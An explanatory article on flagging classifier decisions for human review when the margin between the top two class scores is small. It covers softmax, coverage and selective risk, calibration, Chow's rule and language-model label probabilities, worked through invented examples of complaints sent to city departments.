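# Flagging disputable classifications by the margin between the top two class scores

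## Classifiers, class scores and sending cases to a person

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into a fixed set of categories. For example, it might sort emails into spam and legitimate mail, cell images into normal and abnormal, or letters to a city office by the department that should answer them. It usually gives every category a score and picks the highest, but sometimes the second-highest score is nearly as high. Flagging by margin means measuring the gap between the top two scores, marking decisions with a small gap as disputable, and asking a person to look at them.

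### From scores to a decision

Take a city office that uses a classifier to send residents' complaints to one of three departments: Housing, Noise or Roads. For each complaint the classifier computes three numbers, one per department. These are the class scores. In a neural network they first come out as logits, raw numbers on no fixed scale: a logit can be negative or very large, and the three need not add up to anything in particular. A formula known as softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every number positive, and then divides each result by the total, which makes them sum to one. For K categories with logits z_1 to z_K:

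probability of category k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose the logits for one complaint are 4.09 for Housing, 3.66 for Noise and 0 for Roads. Their exponentials are 59.7, 38.9 and 1, and dividing each by the total of 99.6 gives .60, .39 and .01. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these results, because only the differences between logits matter. Doubling the logits widens those differences and gives .70, .30 and .00, which keeps the departments in the same order but increases Housing's lead.

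That complaint is case A, in which a resident writes about a neighbour's boiler that rattles through the wall at night. It could plausibly go to Housing or to Noise, and hardly to Roads. Case B is about scaffolding on a block of flats, with drilling and a blocked kerb, and its scores are .55 for Housing, .23 for Noise and .22 for Roads. Here Housing has one clear lead over two weak rivals. (Both cases are invented.)

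An ordinary classifier reports only the category with the highest score. Cases A and B both go to Housing, and so does case C, a complaint about damp with a Housing score of .97. The three decisions look the same in the office's records, which omit the information the scores held about how close the other categories came. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes always returning a prediction as both the key function of such models and a drawback, since a model may struggle to tell the categories apart for some inputs.

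### Flags, coverage and selective risk

To use that information, the office needs a confidence score, meaning any number that ranks cases from least to most trustworthy. The usual choice is the top score, which is the leader's score. The margin is the leader's score minus the score of the runner-up, the category in second place. In the running example, case B is the less trustworthy decision by top score (.55 against .60), but case A is less trustworthy by margin (.21 against .32).

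The office then picks a threshold. Any case whose confidence score falls below it is flagged as disputable and goes to a human reviewer, who decides or checks it. Coverage is the share of cases that are not flagged, which the classifier decides alone. Selective risk is the error rate among those unflagged cases. The ten invented complaints below are ordered by margin, with a note of whether the classifier chose the right department.

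| Case | Leader's score | Runner-up's score | Margin | Classifier right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | .97 | .02 | .95 | yes |
| D | .93 | .05 | .88 | yes |
| E | .90 | .08 | .82 | yes |
| F | .85 | .12 | .73 | yes |
| G | .80 | .17 | .63 | no |
| H | .74 | .22 | .52 | yes |
| B | .55 | .23 | .32 | yes |
| A | .60 | .39 | .21 | no |
| I | .52 | .41 | .11 | yes |
| J | .49 | .46 | .03 | no |

With no flags, the classifier gets three of the ten complaints wrong. A threshold of .25 flags A, I and J, so coverage is 7/10, or 70%. One of the seven remaining decisions is wrong, so selective risk is 1/7, about 14%. The reviewer reads three complaints and finds two mistakes.

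A threshold of .60 flags B and H as well. Coverage drops to 50%, and selective risk rises to 1/5, or 20%. The office reviews more cases but has a higher error rate on the rest, because B and H were both right, while G, a mistake with a wide margin, remains in the smaller pool. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) gives the exact condition under which raising the threshold never increases selective risk: for any two thresholds, the cases between them must be right no more often than the cases above the higher one. The condition fails here because the cases in the table between .25 and .60 are always right, and those above .60 are right only four times in five.

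Part of the oddity comes from the changing denominator. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) also reports generalized risk, which is the number of unflagged mistakes divided by the total number of cases. For the ten complaints it is 10% at both thresholds, because the same single error goes unflagged. The thyroid study also sends its deferred images to a separate radiologist pathway and does not count them as correct, which is sound because flagging an image does not classify it correctly.

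The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. For the ten complaints, selective risk is zero up to 40% coverage, jumps to 20% when G is included, falls to 14% at 70% coverage, jumps to 25% when A is included, and reaches 30% when the classifier decides every case. The curve is jagged because there are only ten cases, and with thousands it is usually smoother. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) tested an image classifier that was wrong on about 6.5% of photographs in ten categories, and flagged images by their top score. On roughly 5,000 test images, selective risk was 4.9% at 96% coverage, 1.5% at 85%, and 0.9% at 79%, where about a fifth of the images were flagged.

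Two classifiers with the same accuracy can have very different curves, because accuracy fixes only the right-hand end. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, and each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Two of the systems were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time alone. For system and clinician together to reach 76%, one system needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. Stated confidence is different from a softmax margin, but the same point about accuracy applies to both. The office should want to know whether the mistakes are concentrated at the low end of the ranking.

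### Calibration

Softmax outputs look like probabilities because they are positive and sum to one, but they may not be calibrated, meaning that they may not match observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example that out of 100 predictions, each with confidence .8, about 80 should be correct. The common measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by top score, takes the gap in each group between the average top score and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Guo and colleagues found that a small network of an older design had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a much deeper one was more accurate and substantially overconfident. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey from 2026, still reports significant miscalibration, usually towards overconfidence.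 We therefore can't tell whether the .60 in case A means that the classifier gets 60 in 100 such complaints right without checking its scores against outcomes.

Flagging depends mainly on how well the scores rank cases, which is a separate property from how well they are calibrated. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) compared a single network with an average of two networks on 917 cervical cell images. Their accuracies were 96.6% and 97.3%, with no significant difference. The averaged version was worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error of .034 against .025, but it ranked cases better. When predictions were ordered by top score, the averaged version made no mistakes in its most confident 72.8%, while the single network made its first mistake after 18.3%. The same result holds for the margin, because top score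 and margin give the same order when there are only two categories. Those two percentages depend heavily on where one confident mistake falls. More stable evidence is that averaging roughly halved the area under the risk-coverage curve and reduced it in all five splits of the data. The averaged version also missed more abnormal cells, 14 against 10, which selective risk doesn't reflect because it treats all errors alike.

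A classifier can also have a low average calibration error while performing worse on one class than on another. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared language models that screen text for harmful content. Among the models ranked, the one with the lowest pooled calibration error also missed more harmful items than any other.

The standard fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number fitted on cases with known answers. It never changes which class scores highest. Albzour and Lam say that it also preserves the ranking of predictions, which is true for a single network with two categories but can fail with three. Dividing the logits of A and B by 0.5 gives scores of (.70, .30, .00) for A and (.75, .13, .12) for B. Judged by the top score, A was the safer decision before scaling, and B is safer after it. An office that recalibrates its classifier should therefore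 redraw the risk-coverage curve and not assume that the old threshold still flags the same complaints.

### Reject option, abstention, selective classification, deferral

The practice is much older than neural networks of the current kind, and its literature has several names for nearly the same thing.

The oldest is the reject option, which goes back to work by C. K. Chow in 1957 and 1970, including a rule that rejects cases whose top score is too low. "Reject" here means that the classifier declines to classify the case. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, say that rejected cases typically go on to a more sophisticated procedure, such as manual classification, and they define accuracy on the accepted cases only. They also note that as the reject rate rises, correct classifications turn into rejects, as happened to case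 I. This vocabulary also distinguishes between reasons for rejecting. Hendrickx and colleagues separate ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot reliably tell the categories apart, from novelty rejection, where the case is unlike anything in the training data. The margin can indicate ambiguity, but it can miss novelty. A letter about a stray dog fits none of the three departments, but their softmax scores must still add up to one, and the margin between the top two can be wide.

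Abstention, the plainest term, means that the model gives no answer, whatever happens next. Doku points out that some systems then fall back on a default, some withhold an automated action, and others escalate the case to a person.

Selective classification provides the measures used here, which are coverage, selective risk and the risk-coverage curve. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) call selective risk "selection risk" in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's formulation, a selective classifier is a pair of functions, one that picks a category and one that decides whether to release the pick or return "don't know". Because the two functions are separate, an office can add the second to a classifier it already owns without retraining it.

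Deferral takes into account how well the reviewer would do on a case. Methods for learning to reject usually assign the same penalty to every rejected case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaces this fixed penalty with the reviewer's own error on the case, and shows that the older approach is the special case in which the reviewer's error never varies. In the paper's example, a model does badly on melanoma without pigment, but should answer despite its uncertainty if the doctor does even worse. The same applies at the city office. Suppose the classifier gets 60 in 100 complaints like case A right, and a reviewer who reads the same letters and knows nothing more gets 55 right. Sending those complaints to the reviewer would make the service worse. A small margin shows that the classifier's decision was close, but not whether the reviewer would do better.

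### Three uses of a flag

A flag can trigger quite different procedures, and the choice of procedure changes what residents experience. The threshold of .25 used earlier flags A, I and J.

The office can withhold the decision on flagged complaints. Seven complaints then go straight to a department, one of them wrongly, and the other three wait for a reviewer. This is the usual arrangement in the literature, and the only one of the three in which selective risk is the error rate of the automatic decisions. It delays case I, which was classified correctly, as much as the two complaints that were misclassified.

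The flag can instead serve as a note on the decision. All ten complaints go out immediately, three of them to the wrong department, but A and J carry a note such as "Housing, possibly Noise". Whether the note helps depends on the clerk who opens the letter, because nobody has a duty to act on it unless the office creates one.

It can instead queue the decision for later inspection. All ten complaints again go out at once, with no note, and someone reads the flagged ones at the end of the week. The same three mistakes take effect, but the inspector can reverse two of them if it isn't too late, and may notice that complaints about boilers keep getting close scores for Housing and Noise. This is often good enough for misdirected letters, but it would be a poor choice for cancer screening, because the patient may already have been told the result was clear by the time anyone checks it.

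## What the margin is and how it differs from other confidence scores

The margin has several versions because classifiers produce different kinds of class scores. Some other confidence scores rank the same complaints in a different order.

### Probabilities and logits

The margin between class probabilities is p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the highest probability and p₂ the second highest. It ranges from 0, when the top two classes tie, to 1, when the top class has all the probability. The margin can also be computed from the two highest logits as z₁ − z₂, which has a minimum of 0 but no upper limit.

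A short calculation connects the two. Softmax divides exp(z₁) and exp(z₂) by the same total, so the total cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities:

p₁ / p₂ = exp(z₁) / exp(z₂) = exp(z₁ − z₂)

Taking logarithms gives z₁ − z₂ = ln(p₁ / p₂), so the logit margin is the log-odds of the top class against the runner-up. In case A the odds are .60 to .39, or 1.54 to 1, and the logit margin is .43. In case B the odds are 2.39 to 1 and the logit margin is .87. An office whose software reports only probabilities can therefore calculate the logit margin from them. If the software divides the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax, multiplying the log-odds by T recovers the original gap. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for systems that rank candidate answers.

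The probability margin also depends on the other categories. Writing m for the logit margin,

p₁ − p₂ = (p₁ + p₂) × (exp(m) − 1) / (exp(m) + 1)

The fraction on the right rises with the logit margin. The factor in front of it is the combined probability of the top two categories, which is .99 in case A and .78 in case B. Because this factor varies, the two margins can rank cases differently. For example, an invented case K with scores (.50, .30, .20) has a probability margin of .20, just below case A's .21, but a logit margin of .51, above case A's .43. K's probability margin is smaller only because Roads has a fifth of the total probability.

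Softmax does not suit every model that produces usable logits. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) studied three models that classify photographs by comparing them with text descriptions. One of them, SigLIP, was trained to judge each image-caption pair separately, so they did not apply softmax to its logits. The logit margin works for all three models because it does not require softmax.

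### Distances, votes and points

A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, separates two categories with a flat boundary and uses a case's distance from that boundary as its confidence. Liang and colleagues extend this idea to many categories and to neural networks. The last layer of a network usually computes each category's logit as a weighted sum of features plus a constant. Dividing the logit by the length of the category's weight vector (its list of weights) gives the signed distance to that category's flat boundary. Their geometric margin is the largest of these distances minus the second largest.

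The distance margin and the logit margin can differ in which class leads, as well as in size. Suppose Housing has a logit of 4 and a weight vector of length 2, while Noise has a logit of 3 and a weight vector of length 1. Dividing each logit by the length of its weight vector gives distances of 2 for Housing and 3 for Noise, so Noise has the larger distance even though the classifier picks Housing. The two margins rank cases identically when all the weight vectors have the same length.

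Other classifiers compare a new case with stored examples. Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2018), in *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification*, work with classifiers that keep a few typical examples of each category, known as prototypes, and give a new case the category of the nearest one. Here a small distance is good, so the subtraction runs the other way:

relative similarity = (d⁻ − d⁺) / (d⁻ + d⁺)

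where d⁺ is the distance to the nearest prototype and d⁻ is the distance to the nearest prototype of any other category. A complaint at distance 2 from a Housing prototype and 3 from a Noise prototype scores 1/5, or .20. A complaint at distances 20 and 21 scores 1/41, or about .02, even though the gap is again 1. Because of the division, this margin also falls for cases that are far from everything, which the margin on softmax probabilities need not do.

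The margin is simpler to calculate from votes. If 100 small classifiers vote on a complaint and 60 choose Housing, 39 Noise and 1 Roads, the margin is 21 votes, or 0.21. With few voters, the margin can take only a few values. A method that looks at the three most similar past complaints can only produce votes of 3–0, 2–1 or 1–1–1, so there are three possible margins and many complaints share the same one.

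A margin can even come from hand-written rules. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) sorted 438 research papers on detecting deepfakes into six categories by searching their titles and abstracts for keywords. Each keyword rule was worth 1 to 4 points, and the category with the most points won. Raza called a classification high-confidence if the winner had at least 3 points and led by at least 2, and medium if it had at least 2 points and led by at least 1. About 52% of the papers were high, 32% medium and 8% low, and the remaining 8% matched no keyword. The minimum score is sensible because a lead of 2 to 0 rests on very little text. But Raza did not check the labels against a hand-labelled sample, so the bands don't show how often the labels were right.

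### One scorer and distinct categories

Jiang and colleagues state a condition that applies to all these versions. The margin is meaningful when one predictor scores a common set of candidates and the top two are distinct alternatives on a common scale.

This requirement is easy to break by accident. If the Housing and Noise departments each bought their own program to recognise their own complaints, a .60 from one and a .39 from the other would not give a margin of .21, because nothing ensures that the two programs use the same scale. Raza's points have a mild form of the same problem. The category for videos of public figures has the most rules, and so more chances to collect points, which is why Raza broke ties against it.

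Overlapping categories can also make the margin misleading. Suppose the office adds a fourth category called "Housing repairs". A letter about a broken window may now score .48 for Housing and .47 for Housing repairs, and the small margin reflects the overlap between the categories more than any doubt about the letter. Sahoo and colleagues faced this problem in their main test, where the models scored bird photographs for 200 species but the decision was only whether the bird was a waterbird or a landbird. They pooled the species scores into those two classes before taking the margin, so a model that scores two kinds of albatross almost equally can still show a large margin for waterbird.

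### Cases A and B under five scores

The usual alternatives to the margin are the top score and entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over all the categories. Its formula is −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … ), which gives 0 when one category has all the probability and reaches its maximum when all categories are equally likely. High entropy means low confidence, so an office using it flags the cases with the highest values first. Another option is the ratio of the highest probability to the second highest, but it always ranks cases in the same order as the logit margin, which is the logarithm of that ratio.

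| Score | Case A | Case B | Flagged first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | .21 | .32 | A |
| Ratio of leader to runner-up | 1.54 | 2.39 | A |
| Logit margin | .43 | .87 | A |
| Top score | .60 | .55 | B |
| Entropy | .72 | 1.00 | B |

The disagreement comes from how the probability outside the top category is divided. In case A, that probability is .40, and nearly all of it goes to Noise. In case B it is .45, but Noise and Roads split it almost evenly, so both score well below Housing. The top score reflects only the total left over, while the margin also depends on how much of that total goes to the second-highest category. With three categories, a top score of .60 is compatible with any margin from .20, when one other category gets all the rest, to .40, when the other two share it equally.

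Liang and colleagues illustrate this with four equal clusters of points, one in each quarter of a plane, so that the axes are the borders between categories. They flagged the least trustworthy 20% of points according to each score. With the geometric margin, the flagged points lay along the borders, wherever two categories were close. With the top score, they were concentrated near the centre, where all four categories are close together. A point far out along one of the axes resembles case A, since it has two strong candidates and two very unlikely ones.

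With only two categories, these scores all rank the cases identically. The runner-up's probability is 1 − p₁, so the margin is 2p₁ − 1, the ratio is p₁ / (1 − p₁), and entropy depends only on p₁. As p₁ rises above .5, the margin and ratio rise and entropy falls. Sahoo and colleagues point out that the rankings match for their two classes, waterbirds and landbirds. An office with two departments can therefore use any of these scores, as long as it converts its threshold. For example, a top score of .60 is equivalent to a margin of .20.

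With three or more categories, the choice between the margin and the top score matters, and the office can't make it from the class scores alone. Jiang and colleagues prove that two situations can have the same scores and the same accuracy, yet the margin does better in one and the top score in the other. To choose, the office needs cases with known answers, possibly a lot of them. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, found that picking the best confidence score with certainty took between 68% and 91% of the labels in pools of 10,000 images.

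### What happens when the logits are multiplied

The previous section doubled the logits of cases A and B and found that B overtook A by top score. To see why, write the top score in terms of the leader's lead over each of the others:

1 / p₁ = 1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)) + exp(−(z₁ − z₃))

Each term after the 1 is another class's probability divided by the top class's probability. For case A the sum is 1 + .65 + .02 = 1.67, and for case B it is 1 + .42 + .40 = 1.82. A smaller sum means a higher top score, so A has the higher top score.

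Multiplying all the logits by a constant raises each of those terms to the power of that constant, so doubling the logits squares the terms. Case A becomes 1 + .42 + .00 = 1.42 and case B becomes 1 + .17 + .16 = 1.33, so B now has the higher top probability. This happens because squaring shrinks .42 and .40 by a larger proportion than .65. As the constant grows, weak rivals stop affecting the result, even when there are several, and it depends more and more on the strongest rival.

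Trying this requires neither retraining nor access to the logits. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising each probability to the power of the constant and dividing by the new total gives exactly the same result as multiplying the logits by it. The table applies this to the two cases.

| Logits multiplied by | Top score, A and B | Margin, A and B | Logit margin, A and B |
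|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | .52 and .44 | .10 and .16 | .22 and .44 |
| 1 | .60 and .55 | .21 and .32 | .43 and .87 |
| 2 | .70 and .75 | .41 and .62 | .86 and 1.74 |
| 4 | .85 and .95 | .70 and .92 | 1.72 and 3.49 |

The order of the two top scores reverses at a multiplier of just under 1.5. A positive multiplier never changes which of any two cases has the larger logit margin, because it scales both margins by the same factor.

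Rescaling can even give different top scores to two cases that started with the same one. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) makes the general point that the rescaled top score depends on all the class probabilities. If another complaint had scores of (.60, .20, .20), doubling the logits would raise its top score to .82, compared with .70 for case A.

Liang and colleagues prove that when the multiplier is very large, the order by top score becomes the order by logit margin, because only the runner-up's term matters in the sum. The same is true of entropy and of a confidence score built from squared probabilities, as long as no logits are tied. They also drew the risk-coverage curves for their four clusters with the logits multiplied by 0.1, 1, 2 and 4. The classifier made the same decisions each time, but the curves for all three softmax-based scores moved, approaching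 the curve for the logit margin as the multiplier grew. As the multiplier goes to zero, every category approaches the same probability, and categories far behind the top one count almost as much as close ones.

Rescaling the logits can also change how the probability margin ranks cases, although A and B keep their order in the table. Case K starts with a margin of .20, below A's .21, but doubling the logits raises K's margin to .42 and A's to .41. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports the same kind of reordering in trained networks. Across ten networks, the probability margin separated right answers from wrong ones better than a rival confidence score did, and rescaling the logits removed about two-thirds of that advantage.

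Liang and colleagues find this sensitivity disturbing, because a researcher could make a softmax-based score look better or worse just by changing the scale, and no scale is the natural one. This objection seems a little too strong, because temperature scaling fits the multiplier to cases with known answers, and Mattei and Loureiro show that this fit has a single best value whenever the classifier gets at least one of those cases wrong. The fitted scale is a reasonable convention, though it isn't guaranteed to give the best ranking. Changing the scale can also have little effect in practice. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that temperature scaling left the quality of the ranking by top score largely unchanged in tests on photographs in 100 categories.

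Multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change how cases rank by logit margin, but it can change which cases fall below a fixed threshold. If a new version of the office's software doubles every logit, case A's logit margin goes from .43 to .86, and a threshold of .50 no longer flags it. The office would have to double the threshold as well. Some calibration methods instead choose a different temperature for each case, which can change the ranking too.

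### The average and the difference of the top two

Another possible confidence score is the leader's logit on its own, often called the maximum logit. It looks like the top score, but softmax removes information that the maximum logit keeps. Sahoo and colleagues show what that is by splitting the top two logits into their average and their difference:

average = (z₁ + z₂) / 2  difference = z₁ − z₂

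The logit margin is the leading class's logit minus the runner-up's. The leader's logit is the average of the two plus half the margin, and the runner-up's is the average minus half the margin. In case A, the logits are 4.09 and 3.66, so the average is 3.875 and the margin is 0.43.

Adding 10 to all three of case A's logits doesn't change the probabilities or the difference, but it raises the average to 13.875 and the maximum logit to 14.09. Whether this increase means anything depends on the classifier. In the models that Sahoo and colleagues studied, a logit reflects how closely the photograph matches a description, so a high average suggests that the photograph fits the top two descriptions well, and a low average suggests that it fits neither. They call the average "typicality" and the difference "separability".

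The split also gives a whole family of scores. Subtracting w times the runner-up's logit from the leader's gives

z₁ − w z₂ = (1 − w) × average + ((1 + w) / 2) × difference

With w = 1, the average drops out, leaving the logit margin. With w = 0, the result is the maximum logit, and with w = −1, it is the sum of the two logits, which ignores their difference. An office could choose any value between −1 and 1. Dropping the average helps with some decisions but loses useful information for others, depending on what the average reflects.

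### The 1989 digit reader

The rule was in use before most of this analysis existed. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a neural network, built at AT&T Bell Laboratories, that read digits from zip codes on real US mail. It had ten output units, one per digit, and the training target was +1 for the correct digit's unit and −1 for the other nine.

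On a test set of 2,007 handwritten and 700 printed digits, the network got 3.4% wrong. Le Cun and colleagues argued that a user cares less about this figure than about how many digits the machine must reject to reach a given accuracy. Their machine accepted a digit only if it met three conditions:

- the most active output unit was above one threshold
- the second most active unit was below another threshold
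- the difference between the two was above a third threshold

Liang and colleagues trace the logit margin back to this paper. That is broadly right, but the difference between the top two scores was only one part of the paper's rule. The rule compared the activities of output units, which the network had already squashed into a limited range, instead of raw logits.

The extra conditions made sense because the ten outputs did not have to sum to a fixed total. With softmax, if the top score is .90, the runner-up can be at most .10. In the digit reader, two units could both be near +1 if the image looked like both a 3 and a 5, or all ten could be near −1 if it looked like no digit at all. If the top output is −.2 and the runner-up is −.9, the difference of .7 is fairly large even though no unit is close to +1. The threshold on the most active unit can catch such cases.

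To get the error rate down to 1%, the machine had to reject 5.7% of the full test set, or 9% of the handwritten digits taken alone. These numbers are somewhat optimistic because Le Cun and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test set itself, as they acknowledge. They also don't report how each condition performed alone, so the result is evidence for the combined rule, not for the margin in particular. About half of the network's errors came from faulty separation of neighbouring digits, and another quarter came from wrong labels in the data.

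In *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, Denker and leCun turned the same network's outputs into probabilities. They wanted probabilities for likely runner-up categories as well as for the best guess, so that a later stage could combine them with context when reading a string of characters. They collected outputs on a separate set of labelled digits and looked at where each category fell. The outputs for 0 and 1 were well apart, and only those in a small region between the two groups needed to be rejected. They found 3 and 5 much harder to separate. The same margin can therefore mean different things for different pairs of categories, which a single threshold does not account for.

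### Reading a margin from a language model

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is also a classifier in a narrow sense, because it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It calculates these probabilities with the same softmax formula, applied to a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. An office that uses a language model to sort complaints can get a margin from it in three ways.

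The method closest to an ordinary classifier is to ask the model for a one-word answer and read the probabilities of the label tokens. This takes some care, because several tokens can stand for the same label and many tokens aren't labels at all. Suppose the next-token probabilities are .30 for "Housing", .18 for "housing", .312 for "Noise" and .008 for "Roads", with the remaining .20 spread over other tokens. The top two tokens are "Noise" and "Housing", with a margin of .012. But the two spellings of Housing are the same answer, so their probabilities add up to .48. Dividing .48, .312 and .008 by their total of .80 gives .60, .39 and .01, which is case A again, with Housing in the lead and a margin of .21. The division doesn't change the logit margin, since the log-odds of Housing against Noise are .43 either way.

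Two settings can distort these numbers. Many systems let the user change the temperature, which rescales the logits as described above, so the office should record the temperature along with the margin. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the label probabilities also depend on that text. The token "Housing" will often have a probability near one after a paragraph ending "so this is a matter for Housing", even if the letter fits another class almost as well. Mattei and Loureiro cite earlier research finding that language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training, but that later reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning both make calibration worse.

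If the label probabilities aren't available, the office can ask the same question many times and count the answers. Twelve answers of Housing and eight of Noise out of 20 give a margin on votes of .20. The temperature must be above zero, or the model will normally give the same answer every time. If the true probabilities are those of case A, the margin from 20 answers has a standard error of about .22, as large as the margin. Reducing the error to .05 takes nearly 400 answers per complaint, so a few repeats can identify lopsided cases but can't rank the close ones.

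The easiest method is to ask the model to state its confidence in each class. It might reply with 60 for Housing, 39 for Noise and 1 for Roads, which gives a margin of 21. The model generates these numbers as text, so they need not match its token probabilities or even add up to 100. Jiang and colleagues asked language models to name five possible diseases for each patient and state a confidence for each. For very rare diseases, the stated confidence was far too high. In some models, it separated right answers from wrong ones at a rate close to chance. It worked quite well in one model, where a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one in about 90% of comparisons. An office would have to test this method on its own model and letters.

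All three methods assume that the model chooses from a fixed list. If the office instead asks "What is this complaint about?", there may be no real runner-up. Jiang and colleagues observe that when a model answers freely several times, the two highest-scoring answers are usually the identical string. Subtracting their scores gives zero, which looks like a tie even though the answers agree. Differences in wording cause a similar problem, since "noisy boiler" and "boiler noise" are counted as separate answers. The office can fix this by matching each free answer to one of its departments before counting. But if all 20 answers then come out as Housing, the count doesn't show whether Noise or Roads was the closer alternative.

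## When a small margin is a good reason to flag a case

The usual argument for flagging small margins is that another category scored almost as high, so the classification may well be wrong and a person should check it. This assumes that a check is worth the effort, that a small margin goes with a high chance of error, and that the classifier's mistakes occur mainly where two categories have close scores.

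### Chow's rule

Suppose the class scores are true probabilities, so 60% of complaints that look like case A belong to Housing. Suppose also that the office loses 1 unit for each misdirected complaint and c units for each review, where c covers the reviewer's time and occasional mistakes.

If the classifier decides a complaint alone, its best choice is the leader, which is wrong with probability 1 − p₁, so the expected cost is 1 − p₁. If a reviewer decides, the cost is c. The office should therefore flag the complaint when

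1 − p₁ > c

Flagging one complaint doesn't change the expected loss from any other, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each complaint also gives the lowest total. This is Chow's rule, the optimal rejection rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970). The same argument works when some mistakes are worse than others. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) states the general version, which compares c with the expected loss from the classifier's decision.

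The rule also limits how many complaints get flagged. Every flagged complaint has an error chance above c, so if the rule flags a share R of all complaints and the classifier decides them all anyway, its errors on the flagged ones will amount to at least c × R of all complaints. R therefore can't exceed the classifier's overall error rate divided by c. Hellman and Raviv (1970) derived this bound for two categories in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*. If the classifier gets 10% of complaints wrong and c is .25, the rule will flag at most 40% of them.

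Many offices can't put a price on a review, but they can still use the ranking behind the rule. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three goals: the lowest total cost, the highest coverage at a target selective risk, and the lowest selective risk at a target coverage. For all three, the best strategy is to flag cases in order of their chance of error, starting with the highest, and only the stopping point differs. This holds even for a poor classifier, as long as the ranking uses the real chance of error, not the classifier's estimate. The paper calls an uncertainty score "proper" if it puts cases in that order.

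With two categories and true probabilities, the margin passes this test. It equals 2p₁ − 1, so Chow's rule becomes

flag when the margin is below 1 − 2c

In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) give the example of c = .2, where the classifier decides alone only when its top probability is above .8, which means a margin above .6. They note that the exact probability above .8 doesn't matter, because .88 and .96 lead to the same decision. The scores only need to fall on the correct side of the threshold, which is much easier to meet than being true probabilities everywhere.

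### Three or more categories

With more than two categories, cases with the same margin can have different chances of error. At a margin of m the runner-up has p₁ − m, and the other K − 2 categories share whatever remains. If they have nothing, the top two add up to 1, so p₁ is (1 + m)/2. If they all tie with the runner-up, then p₁ + (K − 1)(p₁ − m) = 1. These are the two extremes, so

(1 + (K − 1)m) / K ≤ p₁ ≤ (1 + m) / 2

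With three categories and a margin of .2, the top probability can be anywhere from .47 to .60, so the chance of error can be from 40% to 53%. With ten categories and the same margin, the chance of error can reach 72%. The range narrows as the margin grows. With three categories and a margin of .8, the chance of error is between 10% and 13%.

The bounds also show how far a margin threshold can depart from Chow's rule. A case is always worth reviewing if its margin is below 1 − 2c, because its error chance is then above c, and never worth reviewing if its margin is above 1 − cK/(K − 1). For three categories and c = .2, these limits are .6 and .7, and between them the decision depends on the third category's probability. The gap between the limits is always smaller than c, so when a review costs a small fraction of what a mistake costs, a margin threshold and Chow's rule give the same decision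 for nearly every case.

Chow's rule and a margin threshold can disagree badly when reviews are expensive. At c = .42 the limits are .16 and .37, and cases A and B, with margins of .21 and .32, both fall between them. Chow's rule flags B, which has a 45% chance of error, and leaves A, which has a 40% chance, to the classifier. No margin threshold can flag B without also flagging A, because A's margin is smaller.

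### What the reviewer can choose

The value of a review depends on which departments the reviewer can choose from, as well as on how likely the classifier is to be wrong. A reviewer who can pick any department, and who always recognises the right one if it is offered, raises the chance of a correct decision from p₁ to 1, a gain of 1 − p₁. If the office's screen offers only the leader and the runner-up, the same reviewer can correct a mistake only when the runner-up is right, so the gain is p₂.

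| Case | Scores | Margin | Gain with any department | Gain with top two only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (.60, .39, .01) | .21 | .40 | .39 |
| B | (.55, .23, .22) | .32 | .45 | .23 |
| K | (.50, .30, .20) | .20 | .50 | .30 |
| L | (.62, .38, .00) | .24 | .38 | .38 |

B is a slightly better use of time than A for the reviewer with a free choice. A is much better for the reviewer with two options, because half of the misclassified complaints like B belong to Roads, which the screen doesn't offer. The margin also puts A before B, but it isn't the right score for a two-option review. The office would flag K before L because K has the smaller margin, even though the two-option reviewer gains more from L.

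The margin therefore matches neither gain exactly, but it equals 1 minus their sum, since p₁ − p₂ = 1 − [(1 − p₁) + p₂]. If half of an office's reviews consider every department and half consider only the top two, the average gain is (1 − margin)/2, so flagging the smallest margins is the best policy. That average is .395 for case A and .34 for case B. An office that doesn't know how many departments its reviewers consider could defend using the margin on these grounds, even if its scores were true probabilities.

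### Shortlists

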